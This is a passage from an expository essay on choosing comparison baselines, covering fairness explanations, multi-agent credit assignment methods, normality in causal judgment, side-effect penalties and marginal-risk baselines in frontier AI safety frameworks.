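This example doesn't exactly match the method in the first paper, which compares one person with two averages, but a similar problem arises. The first applicant's income contributes 10 when compared with one average and 5 when compared with the other. Suppose another feature contributes 10 in both comparisons. Income then makes up half of the first explanation and a third of the second, although the applicant and the model are the same. Training the model to remove this difference pushes it to rely less on income. Someone who blames discrimination for the income gap between the groups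 might welcome that, but the difference in explanations isn't evidence that the model uses income differently for the two groups.

Each method reduced its own measure of inconsistency on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, from 0.19 to 0.07 with separate averages and from 0.56 to 0.21 with a shared one. We can't use these results to judge which reference point is better, because each model was trained on the measure that the paper reports.

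Using a shared average also requires choosing which group to average over. Popoola and Sheppard prove that the average cancels out of the comparison when the model's sensitivities are roughly constant, but their final score rescales each explanation to the same length before comparing them, so the average no longer cancels. If the other feature again contributes 10 throughout, the two applicants' explanations differ by about 0.05 with group 0's average and 0.07 with group 1's.

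## Credit for one action among many

A team of learning agents often receives a single reward for its joint result. If each agent learns from that reward alone, it reinforces useful actions, redundant actions and actions with no effect equally. Measuring what each action contributed requires a comparison world, as judging harm and fairness does. In credit assignment, though, many choices of baseline don't change what the agents learn on average.

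### What replaces an agent's action

The usual starting point is the difference reward, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's scheme of clamping one agent's action. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, write it as

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

Here s is the state, a is the list of everyone's actions, a₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i, and cᵢ is agent i's default action. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so if the others' actions stay the same, any change in agent i's action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

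Someone still has to choose the default action. Wolpert and Tumer avoided this with the "aristocrat utility", which averages over the agent's own policy πᵢ:

AUᵢ = R(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | s) R(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

An agent gets positive credit if its action turned out better than what it usually does in that state.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues extended this idea to long-term results with COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). COMA replaces R with Q(s, a), the return the team can expect after the joint action a. A neural network called a critic learns Q from experience, so nobody has to rerun the episode with a different action. The drawback is that the critic has to estimate the results of actions the agent didn't take.

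The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, combines many comparisons. If the agents join the team one at a time, each changes the reward when it joins, and its credit is the average of that change over every possible order. The credits always add up to the difference in reward between the whole team acting and nobody acting. Ten agents can join in more than 3.6 million orders, but the calculation needs only the rewards of the 1,024 possible teams.

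### Two callers and two keys

Suppose two agents both act and the team earns 1. In one case they each phone the fire brigade, and either call would have been enough. In the other they each turn a key to open a vault, and both keys are needed. Each agent's policy is to act 80 percent of the time. Each agent's credit is then:

| Method | Two callers | Two keys |
|---|---|---|
| No-op as the default | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
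| Average over the agent's policy | 1 − (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0 | 1 − (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.2 |
| Shapley value | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |

When the no-op is the comparison action, the credits add up to 0 for the callers and 2 for the key holders, although the team earned 1 in both cases. The callers get no credit for much the same reason that the but-for test fails in cases of preemption.

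The Shapley value divides the reward exactly, so it suits sharing out prize money, but it is less suitable for training. Suppose the team loses 0.3 for each call, so one call leaves 0.7 and two calls leave 0.4. If both agents call, each has a difference reward of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, which correctly discourages the extra call. But each has a Shapley value of (0.7 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.2 and would get 0 by staying silent, so agents that maximize their own Shapley values would both keep calling.

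(An equal split also has uses outside teams. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, divide a change in a language model's confidence among the words of its prompt. Where the network multiplies two quantities that both change, they assign half of the joint effect to each, which amounts to averaging over the two orders of change.)

The difference reward can fail to credit useful actions when agents depend on each other. If only one agent turns its key, the vault stays shut with or without that action, so the agent gets no credit for doing half of what was needed. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a remedy called D++, which adds imaginary copies of the agent. If a copy turned the other key, the vault would open, so the action earns credit.

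### When the baseline cancels

The table makes the default action look decisive, but in a common method of training it affects only the noise. Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters of an agent's policy after each trial, in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here ∇ log π(a) is the change in the parameters that makes the chosen action a more likely, and b is the baseline. Suppose b can depend on the state and on what the other agents did, but not on a, and that the agents choose their actions independently in each state. Averaged over the agent's own choices, the baseline contributes

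Σₐ π(a) × b × ∇ log π(a) = b × Σₐ ∇π(a) = b × ∇ Σₐ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a). The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters. Every such baseline therefore gives the same average update.

For example, suppose the agent is one of the key holders, its partner always turns the other key, and its only parameter is its probability of acting, currently 0.8. Then ∇ log π is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for acting and −1 / 0.2 = −5 for not acting.

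| Baseline | b | Update after acting | Update after not acting | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of not acting | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average over the policy | 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Default of acting | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Least noisy baseline | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Turning the key gets a credit of 1, 0.2, 0 or 0.8, depending on the baseline, but the agent learns to turn it at the same average rate with each. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) restates Wolpert and Tumer's theorem that the policy average is the best baseline by a measure called learnability. The table shows that it isn't always the least noisy one. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula behind the credit of 0.2. The formula averages the rewards after weighting each by the square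 of ∇ log π.

The default action in a definition of harm similarly cancels out when harm has no extra weight. The baseline in a side-effect penalty generally doesn't. If the penalty applies only to losses, or to gains as well as losses, it isn't a plain subtraction, so changing the baseline can favour one action over another.

Even a baseline that is simply subtracted does not cancel out when comparing actions if the agent's earlier actions affect it, as they do with the stepwise inaction baseline. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and, one step later, receives 1 in the good room or 0 in the bad one, whatever it does there. If the default at each step is a no-op, its difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0 in the good room and 0 − 0 = 0 in the bad one. An agent that maximizes the sum of its difference rewards therefore has no reason to choose the good room.

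Castellini and colleagues train agents on a sum of this kind, using the policy average instead of the no-op, and offer a proof that this leaves the expected update unchanged. The proof works for a single step, but over several steps their baseline includes rewards in later states, which the current action can change. In the two-room example, the baseline would cancel the entire reward. COMA avoids this problem in principle because it subtracts a baseline for the current state only and keeps the whole long-term return in the other term.

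### Separating skill from luck

Even when an agent works alone, luck and its own later actions affect the reward. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) gives the example of Alice, who joins a soccer game in a new city. She plays rather badly, but her partner Megan turns out to be strong and scores the winning goal. An ordinary policy gradient would reinforce everything Alice did.

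Suppose half of all partners are strong, and a team wins 90 percent of its games with a strong partner and 10 percent with a weak one. Before the game, Alice's team has a 50 percent chance of winning. If that chance is the baseline and a win counts as 1, each of Alice's actions in a game she wins gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the baseline also takes into account that her partner, Megan, turned out to be strong, it rises to 0.9 and the credit falls to 0.1.

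A baseline like this uses information from after the action, so the proof needs another condition. Let X be the agent's situation, A its action, and Φ the information that the baseline takes from later events. The baseline still cancels if A and Φ are independent given X, meaning that once X is known, Φ doesn't help predict the action. The actions then have their usual probabilities π(a) for any value of Φ, so the sum is still zero.

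Megan's skill meets this condition because Alice had no influence on it, but the number of shots Megan took doesn't, because it depends partly on Alice's passes. If Φ included the final score, the baseline would always equal the result, so every credit would be zero and Alice would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues also show how to correct for a Φ that isn't independent, by multiplying the baseline by π(A | X) / P(A | X, Φ), but this correction can add noise.

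When the condition holds, credit with the hindsight baseline varies no more than credit with the ordinary one, and the average update is the same. The dispute about Lucky's bet therefore hardly matters for training, because a program learning to bet would receive the same average update whether we keep the coin's actual result or toss it again.

In practice, the agent doesn't know which later events it influenced. Mesnard and colleagues train one network to summarize each episode in a way that predicts the return, and another to guess the agent's action from that summary. They penalize the summary to the extent that it makes the action easier to guess.

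One test of the hindsight method used a task called Key-to-Door. The agent can pick up a key in one room, which earns no immediate reward, and then collects up to ten apples in the next room. In the last room, it earns 1 for opening a door if it has the key. In the noisier version, the apples are randomly worth either 1 each or 10 each, so the reward for the door is small compared with the variation in reward from the apples. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80 percent chance of opening the door, while the hindsight method learned quickly and consistently. In a simpler task, the hindsight method performed worse when there was very little randomness. Its summaries still carried some information about the action, so the method treated results the agent had produced as due to chance.

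### When later agents respond

The independence condition also matters for agents that act in turn. On the conveyor belt, the second robot tries to catch the vase only if the first hasn't lifted it, and its attempts succeed 90 percent of the time. Suppose the first robot lifts the vase with probability 0.8, and the team earns 1 if the vase survives. Lifting raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 1, so the correct average update to the first robot's probability of lifting is 0.1.

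The aristocrat utility holds the second robot's action fixed. But that action is evidence about what the first robot did, because the second catches a vase only when the first has left it on the belt. The condition therefore fails, and the average update is 0.28 instead of 0.1. If each lift reduced the team's reward by 0.2, the first robot would learn to lift more often, even though lifting less would be better for the team.

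Deshmukh and colleagues therefore hold fixed only what earlier agents have done and let later agents respond. Their "sequential aristocrat utility" gives agent k an expected credit of

E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁]

Before the first robot acts, the vase has a 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 chance of surviving. The robot's credit is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 for lifting the vase and 0.9 − 0.98 = −0.08 for leaving it, so the average update is 0.1, the correct value. We might still hold the second robot's action fixed when asking which robot saved the vase, but not when deciding how often the first robot should lift it.

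### A default for steering

COMA averages over a finite list of actions, but steering angles are continuous. In *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, Huang (2027) instead picks the default at random from the agent's own past actions, so the default changes as the agent learns. In one simulation, two cars learned to steer slightly left around oncoming traffic, and their most common default changed from driving almost straight to turning slightly left.

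With three controlled cars and two obstacle vehicles, Huang's method had a collision rate of 6.7 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of five rival methods. With seven controlled cars, the rates were 9.1 and 29.3 percent. These gaps exaggerate the value of the default, because most of the rivals could choose only among five coarse commands such as "left lane" and "faster". In a fairer comparison, Huang gave several versions the same continuous steering, and the sampled default still did better than a fixed default of zero, an average of 32 past actions and a continuous version of COMA. Huang ran each experiment only three times.

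The cancellation argument also applies to a fixed default of zero, so a better average update can't explain the sampled default's success. That default may reduce noise, or it may help in some way that the proof doesn't cover. Huang's explanation is that the critic has been trained more on actions the agent often takes.

### Replaying a wildfire

A critic's mistakes about credit are hard to spot because nobody sees what the other actions would have led to. Moghaddasi's benchmark, FLARE, simulates a fire spreading over a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft, each choosing among 20 actions at every step. The simulator can show what another action would have led to by returning to any moment and replaying it with that action and the same random events.

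Moghaddasi trained teams with four kinds of feedback, using eight training runs for each. The difference reward came from replaying one step without the agent's water drop, firebreak or other treatment. The burn score is the average burning time per cell, up to a cap, so lower is better.

| Feedback to each agent | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Reward shared by the whole team | 26.6% |
| Reward for treating cells at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
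| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each alternative in all eight pairs of runs. Two crews that treat the same cell in the same way both get zero reward, like the two callers, so they have a reason to spread out. The cancellation proof doesn't cover this method, because the method uses the difference reward as the reward itself and adds it up over time. The method could therefore have changed the team's goal for the worse, but the fires did less damage as measured by the burn score, which is based on the fire itself.

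Sharing the random events between the two replays made the measurements far more precise. In a test under an earlier version of the rules, using separate random events made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. Nearly half of the measurements were then negative, even though treating a cell can't make the fire burn more.

Moghaddasi also examined four of the trained critics. They predicted the team's return with an R² between 0.91 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But the credit they gave individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large, or 20 to 42 times too large in a more precise check at other moments. They also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as did untrained critics of the same design.

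The training method rescales credit before using it, so the size of the credit may not be what hurt learning. How the credit ranks the actions matters more, but even 256 replays per action left too much noise to tell whether one critic ranked them correctly. Half of the agents' policies in the critic runs had also stopped changing, which makes the 27.0 percent harder to interpret, although new runs without that problem did no better.

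### Teams of language models

Events are easier to replay when agents communicate in writing. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that if a log contains everything the agents read, we can go back to any message, replace it and let the rest of the team continue. This fails if something outside the log affects what follows, such as a website that has since changed.

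The C3 method trains two language models on mathematics problems. One model writes a plan and the other writes a solution. For each problem, C3 samples two plans, and the second model writes four solutions from each. A plan's credit is the average score of its solutions minus the average score of the other plan's solutions. That second average is the baseline, and it leaves out the plan's own solutions so that it doesn't depend on the action being judged.

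Over five training runs, teams trained with C3 solved 82.8 percent of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5 percent for teams whose two models received the same score and 69.3 percent for teams with a learned critic. There was hardly any difference on two easier benchmarks. C3 also ranked alternative messages more accurately than a critic trained on the same data. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 continuations per message, compared with 0.29 for the critic. In a chain of ten agents, though, two halves of the same set of replays hardly agreed on which opening message was best, mainly because the choice of opening message made little difference to the result.

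Li and colleagues use a no-op instead. They remove the first model's message, let the second model answer from the question alone, and credit the first model with the difference. Chen and colleagues object that this measures the value of having the first model at all, not the value of one message compared with another it could have written. The objection matters less for training the first model than for comparing credit between agents, because removal shifts the credit of all the first model's possible messages equally, and an equal shift cancels out in training.

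Compared with a shared reward, removal raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for four models. On AMC23, a smaller benchmark, the effect ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. Li and colleagues report only one run for each setting. They can't apply the method to the second model, because removing it would leave no answer to score.

Rerunning a team also means scoring every new result, which is expensive when the score comes from people, robots or another large model. COSAC, a method from Deshmukh and colleagues, avoids this by fitting a formula to the rewards already collected. The basic formula treats the team's reward as a sum of separate contributions. COSAC samples how later agents would respond to a different action and uses the formula to estimate what the team would have earned.

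They compared the methods on simulated teams in which each agent had four possible actions and every method could score the same number of results. Regret, the reward lost through imperfect choices, was:

| Method | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.273 |

C3 estimated credit much more accurately than the shared reward did, but its replays used up the fixed number of runs and left fewer chances to update the agents. That alone doesn't explain the conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, since they also gave every method the same number of runs. Their task was very different, with two agents, long written messages and more possible things to say, so replays may be worth the runs they use only when each message matters a great deal.

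A sum of separate contributions can't describe a vault that needs both keys. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a similar problem, in which two agents earn a reward only if their choices match in a certain way. The basic formula did worse than a shared reward, but it did better after they added a term for each pair of actions. With language models, COSAC learned faster than a shared reward on science questions and programming tasks, but one task accounted for 81 percent of the programming gain.

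### Steps of reasoning

The credit problem also arises within a single model. A language model may write hundreds of lines of reasoning and receive one reward for the final answer. Standard methods apply that reward equally to every word. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists 56 core methods for dividing the credit more finely, some for reasoning and some for agents.

In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) hide one stretch of reasoning at a time and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. A larger fall gives that stretch more weight in training, so a phrase like "Let me think" should count for less than a calculation that the answer depends on. Training with these weights improved three models on school mathematics problems, and reversing the weights made results worse. The method multiplies updates by a weight instead of subtracting a baseline,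 so the average update may change. It also leaves the rest of the reasoning as written, so if the model states a result twice, hiding either copy may barely change the answer's probability. Both copies would then get little credit, as the two callers did.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) lets later steps change in response to an earlier one. The training program goes back to one step, has the model write several new continuations from there, and compares their rewards. It can choose the step at random or ask the model to find the mistake in a failed attempt. Asking the model worked consistently better than choosing at random, and better than giving every word the same credit.

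## Defaults taken from habit, rules and entitlements

A default action often cancels out when agents learn from credit, but it can decide whether an action counts as harm. People take such defaults from at least three sources: what usually happens, what a rule requires and what someone has a right to. The American waiter's tip was an easy case because custom and fair expectation agree there, but in other cases they differ.

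Suppose Omar goes away for two hot weeks and pays a firm for six visits to water his balcony flowers. The firm's rules require gardeners to make four visits, and most make two. Each visit saves flowers worth 10 dollars. Omar's gardener comes four times.

| Source of the default | Default visits | Flowers saved by default | Verdict on the four visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gardeners usually do | 2 | $20 | Benefit of $20 |
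| What the firm's rule requires | 4 | $40 | Neither |
| What Omar paid for | 6 | $60 | Harm of $20 |

Each default suits a different question. A manager comparing this gardener with colleagues needs to know the usual number of visits. The rulebook is the natural standard for deciding whether to discipline the gardener, and the contract is the natural one for deciding whether the firm owes Omar a refund.

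Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a missed tumour. The family and the hospital may agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital can still argue that using the AI system is the best policy, because it is more accurate than people overall, and that the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy. The family compares the death with the likely outcome of a human diagnosis.

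### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, build defaults into the definition of causation. In one of their examples, the weather is hot, a neighbour doesn't water a homeowner's flowers, and the flowers die. Let H be 1 if it is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers and D be 1 if they die:

D = H × (1 − W)

The flowers would have survived if the weather had been cool or if the neighbour had watered them. The two factors have the same role in the equation, yet many people blame the heat and not the neighbour. If her failure to water the flowers counts as a cause, so does the same failure by everyone else on the street.

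Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of worlds by normality. A world can show that something was a cause only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. They also grade causes, so a cause is stronger if the world that reveals it is more normal. Here the cool world reveals the heat as a cause, and the watered world reveals the neighbour's inaction as one. Four philosophical views about omissions then become four rankings:

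| View | Ranking, most normal first | Causes of the flowers' death |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Cool, actual, watered | The heat |
| Omissions are lesser causes | Cool, watered, actual | Mainly the heat |
| Omissions are always causes | Cool and watered about equal, then actual | The heat and the neighbour |
| It depends on what the neighbour should have done | Watered ranks above actual only if she had a duty or others could expect her to water | The heat, and the neighbour if she promised |

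This ranking serves a different purpose from Lewis's ranking by similarity. In Halpern and Hitchcock's account, the equations alone determine what would have happened, and the normality ranking determines which of those counterfactuals matter when judging causes. Many worlds can be more normal than ours, but on the similarity accounts no world is nearer to ours than our own. A promise makes the watered world more normal but no nearer, because a neighbour who breaks it needs as much of a miracle to pick up the watering can as one who never promised.

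Some worlds may not be comparable in normality. Suppose an assassin decides against poisoning a drink, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The antidote could count as a cause of survival only by comparison with a world where the drink contains poison and no antidote. The poison makes that world abnormal, but the actual world is also abnormal because of the antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock treat neither world as more normal, so the antidote doesn't count as a cause.

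"Normal" can mean common or proper. Halpern and Hitchcock allow both meanings and note how easily people shift from one to the other. Less than a century ago, for example, schools often forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hands, as if what most people do were what everyone should do. The two meanings conflict if the neighbour promised to water the flowers but everyone knows she is unreliable. Jonathan Livengood asked whether people could then escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she would be just as culpable, but that people would call her less of a cause and put some of the responsibility on the homeowner for choosing her. They leave the right ranking to further research and argument.

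### How norms affect what people call a cause

In *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), Knobe and Fraser tested how rules affect judgments about who caused a problem. In their story, a philosophy department lets administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but expects professors to buy their own. Both groups take them anyway. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to take down an important message. Each participant rated one statement from −3 to 3, either that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, although the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one.

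Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 using a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with average scores of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The professor's score was near the midpoint, so these participants were roughly neutral about whether he caused the problem. When the rules allowed him to take pens, his score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53.

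In Roxborough and Cumby's version, habit conflicts with the rule. Assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors aren't allowed to but always do. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, offer a formula for such judgements. They suggest that people imagine an action happening or not happening, and that they imagine the more normal possibility more often. When people imagine the action away, they check whether the outcome disappears. When they imagine it happening, they check whether the outcome would still follow if other conditions varied. If p is how normal the action seems, on a scale from 0 to 1, its causal strength is

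(1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

Let q be how normal the other person's action seems. If the outcome needs both actions, as with the two-key vault, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is q, so the strength is 1 − p + pq. If either action is enough, as with the two calls to the fire brigade, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is p. Suppose a permitted action has a normality of 0.8 and a forbidden one 0.2, and the other person's action is permitted, so q is 0.8. Breaking the rule then raises the strength from 0.84 to 0.96 when the outcome needs both actions, but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 when either is enough.

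Nobody had predicted the second effect, so Icard and colleagues ran two experiments to look for it. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. Versions of the story differed in whether the detector needed one person or two, and in whether Billy was supposed to be there. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether Billy caused the detector to go off. The other experiment used unlikely events instead of broken rules. Each experiment used four stories and recruited 480 people, of whom 426 passed the comprehension checks in one and 370 in the other.

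| Norm | Outcome needs | Norm followed | Norm violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Both causes | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rule | Either cause | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Habit | Both causes | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Habit | Either cause | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Both predictions held for both kinds of norm. When either cause is enough, the rule-breaker gets a lower rating, which is hard to explain if people call someone a cause because they blame them. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, a later study with 1,008 participants, supports two more predictions of the formula. One is that breaking a rule raises a person's rating more when the other person breaks one too. With the numbers above, the rise would be 0.48 instead of 0.12.

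These experiments are good evidence about how people use the word "cause", but not about which baseline to use. The averages mix habit with rules, and anyone measuring harm may need to separate the two, as in Omar's case. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong also found that people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia reached opposing verdicts about what the people in such cases had caused, so it would be circular to use these verdicts to decide whose moral view should set the default.

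### What happens by default and what should happen

A designer could respond by keeping rules out of the baseline. Krakovna defended this approach for side-effect penalties in 2020. A reader had objected that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what shouldn't, as when a car that does nothing runs over a pedestrian, and suggested that an agent should be penalized for changing a good default but should depart from a bad one.

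Krakovna answered that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. Describing what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

The reader replied that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna thought this feeling came partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and suggested the more neutral "someone dying while you are doing nothing". If nobody had deployed the agent and someone died, the death would not be part of the agent's impact.

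That answer works well for a robot that passes a stranger's dying flowers. But suppose Omar's firm replaces its gardener with a robot that never waters anything. Compared with a no-op, the robot has changed nothing. Compared with a world where the firm never bought it, Omar has lost 20 dollars' worth of flowers, because a gardener would probably have come twice. Compared with what he paid for, he has lost 60 dollars' worth, and we can't work out that figure from any description of what happens by default.

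### Measuring an AI model against what is already available

Many companies that release AI models also have to choose a default, because they assess marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk under some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists baselines in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines into pre-AI ones, which exclude modern AI, and post-AI ones, which include the most risk-enabling models already available.

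*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with a pre-AI baseline. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and one group could also use the leading language models of the time, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked the control group from using every known language-model tool, including AI summaries in search results.

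Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference isn't statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With AI, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent without it. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. Newer models may help more.

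The control group shows what novices can do without AI, but most people can now use a chatbot, so novices would not usually work that way. Suppose an older, freely available model would have raised the success rate at growing cells to 66 percent. Against that baseline, the newer models would add less than 3 percentage points instead of 13.5, even though the participants' results with them would be unchanged.

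Developers often use the baseline that includes other models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all referred to it, explicitly or implicitly, in the safety frameworks they had published by October 2025. Under Meta's framework, a model is a critical risk only if a threat "would not occur without this particular model". This is the but-for test, so if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as a critical risk.

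OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to address new laws, but still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

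A good argument for this baseline is that a company controls only its own release, so holding a model back may prevent nothing if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, provided that companies state the increase in absolute terms. The absolute figure matters because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also treats the added risk as minimal if a model with downloadable weights only replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. It adds that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, and that later modifications can weaken a model's safeguards.

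### How the baseline can get worse

Across the industry, this baseline behaves like the stepwise inaction baseline, because each release becomes part of the comparison world for the next one. Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster is 1 percent, each new model adds half a percentage point, and companies accept any increase up to that size. After ten releases, all within the limit, the risk is 6 percent. With a fixed pre-AI baseline, the same limit would have stopped the second release.

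Companies can also lower their safeguards step by step in response to each other. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival should prevent this if companies judge each other's safeguards correctly, because the least careful company has nobody less careful to copy. But Williams and colleagues point out that companies often can't see each other's safeguards and may underestimate them. Suppose two companies each block 90 percent of dangerous requests, each underestimates the other by 5 points, and each aims to stay 1 point ahead. The first estimates the second at 85 and drops to 86. The second then estimates the first at 81 and drops to 82, and the first drops again to 78. Each believes it is the more careful of the two, a mistake that OpenAI's requirement to announce changes and share evidence could expose.

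A company's own contribution to risk also looks smaller when other companies are reckless. A commenter on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* considers three developers who each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Without one of them it is still 96 percent, so each developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points. If the other two were safe, it would be 80 points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

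The claim that one more risky model adds little also depends on facts that companies rarely check. For it to hold, according to Williams and colleagues, attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The claim is even weaker for accidents, such as harmful health advice, because more people are exposed when more people use poorly protected models.

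Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, so each has a marginal contribution of zero. The Shapley value would assign each a fifth. Courts in some places hold every mine liable for failing to protect the worker, even though precautions at one mine alone would not have prevented the cancer either. They compare each mine's conduct with the protection it owed, and the other mines' neglect doesn't lower that standard.
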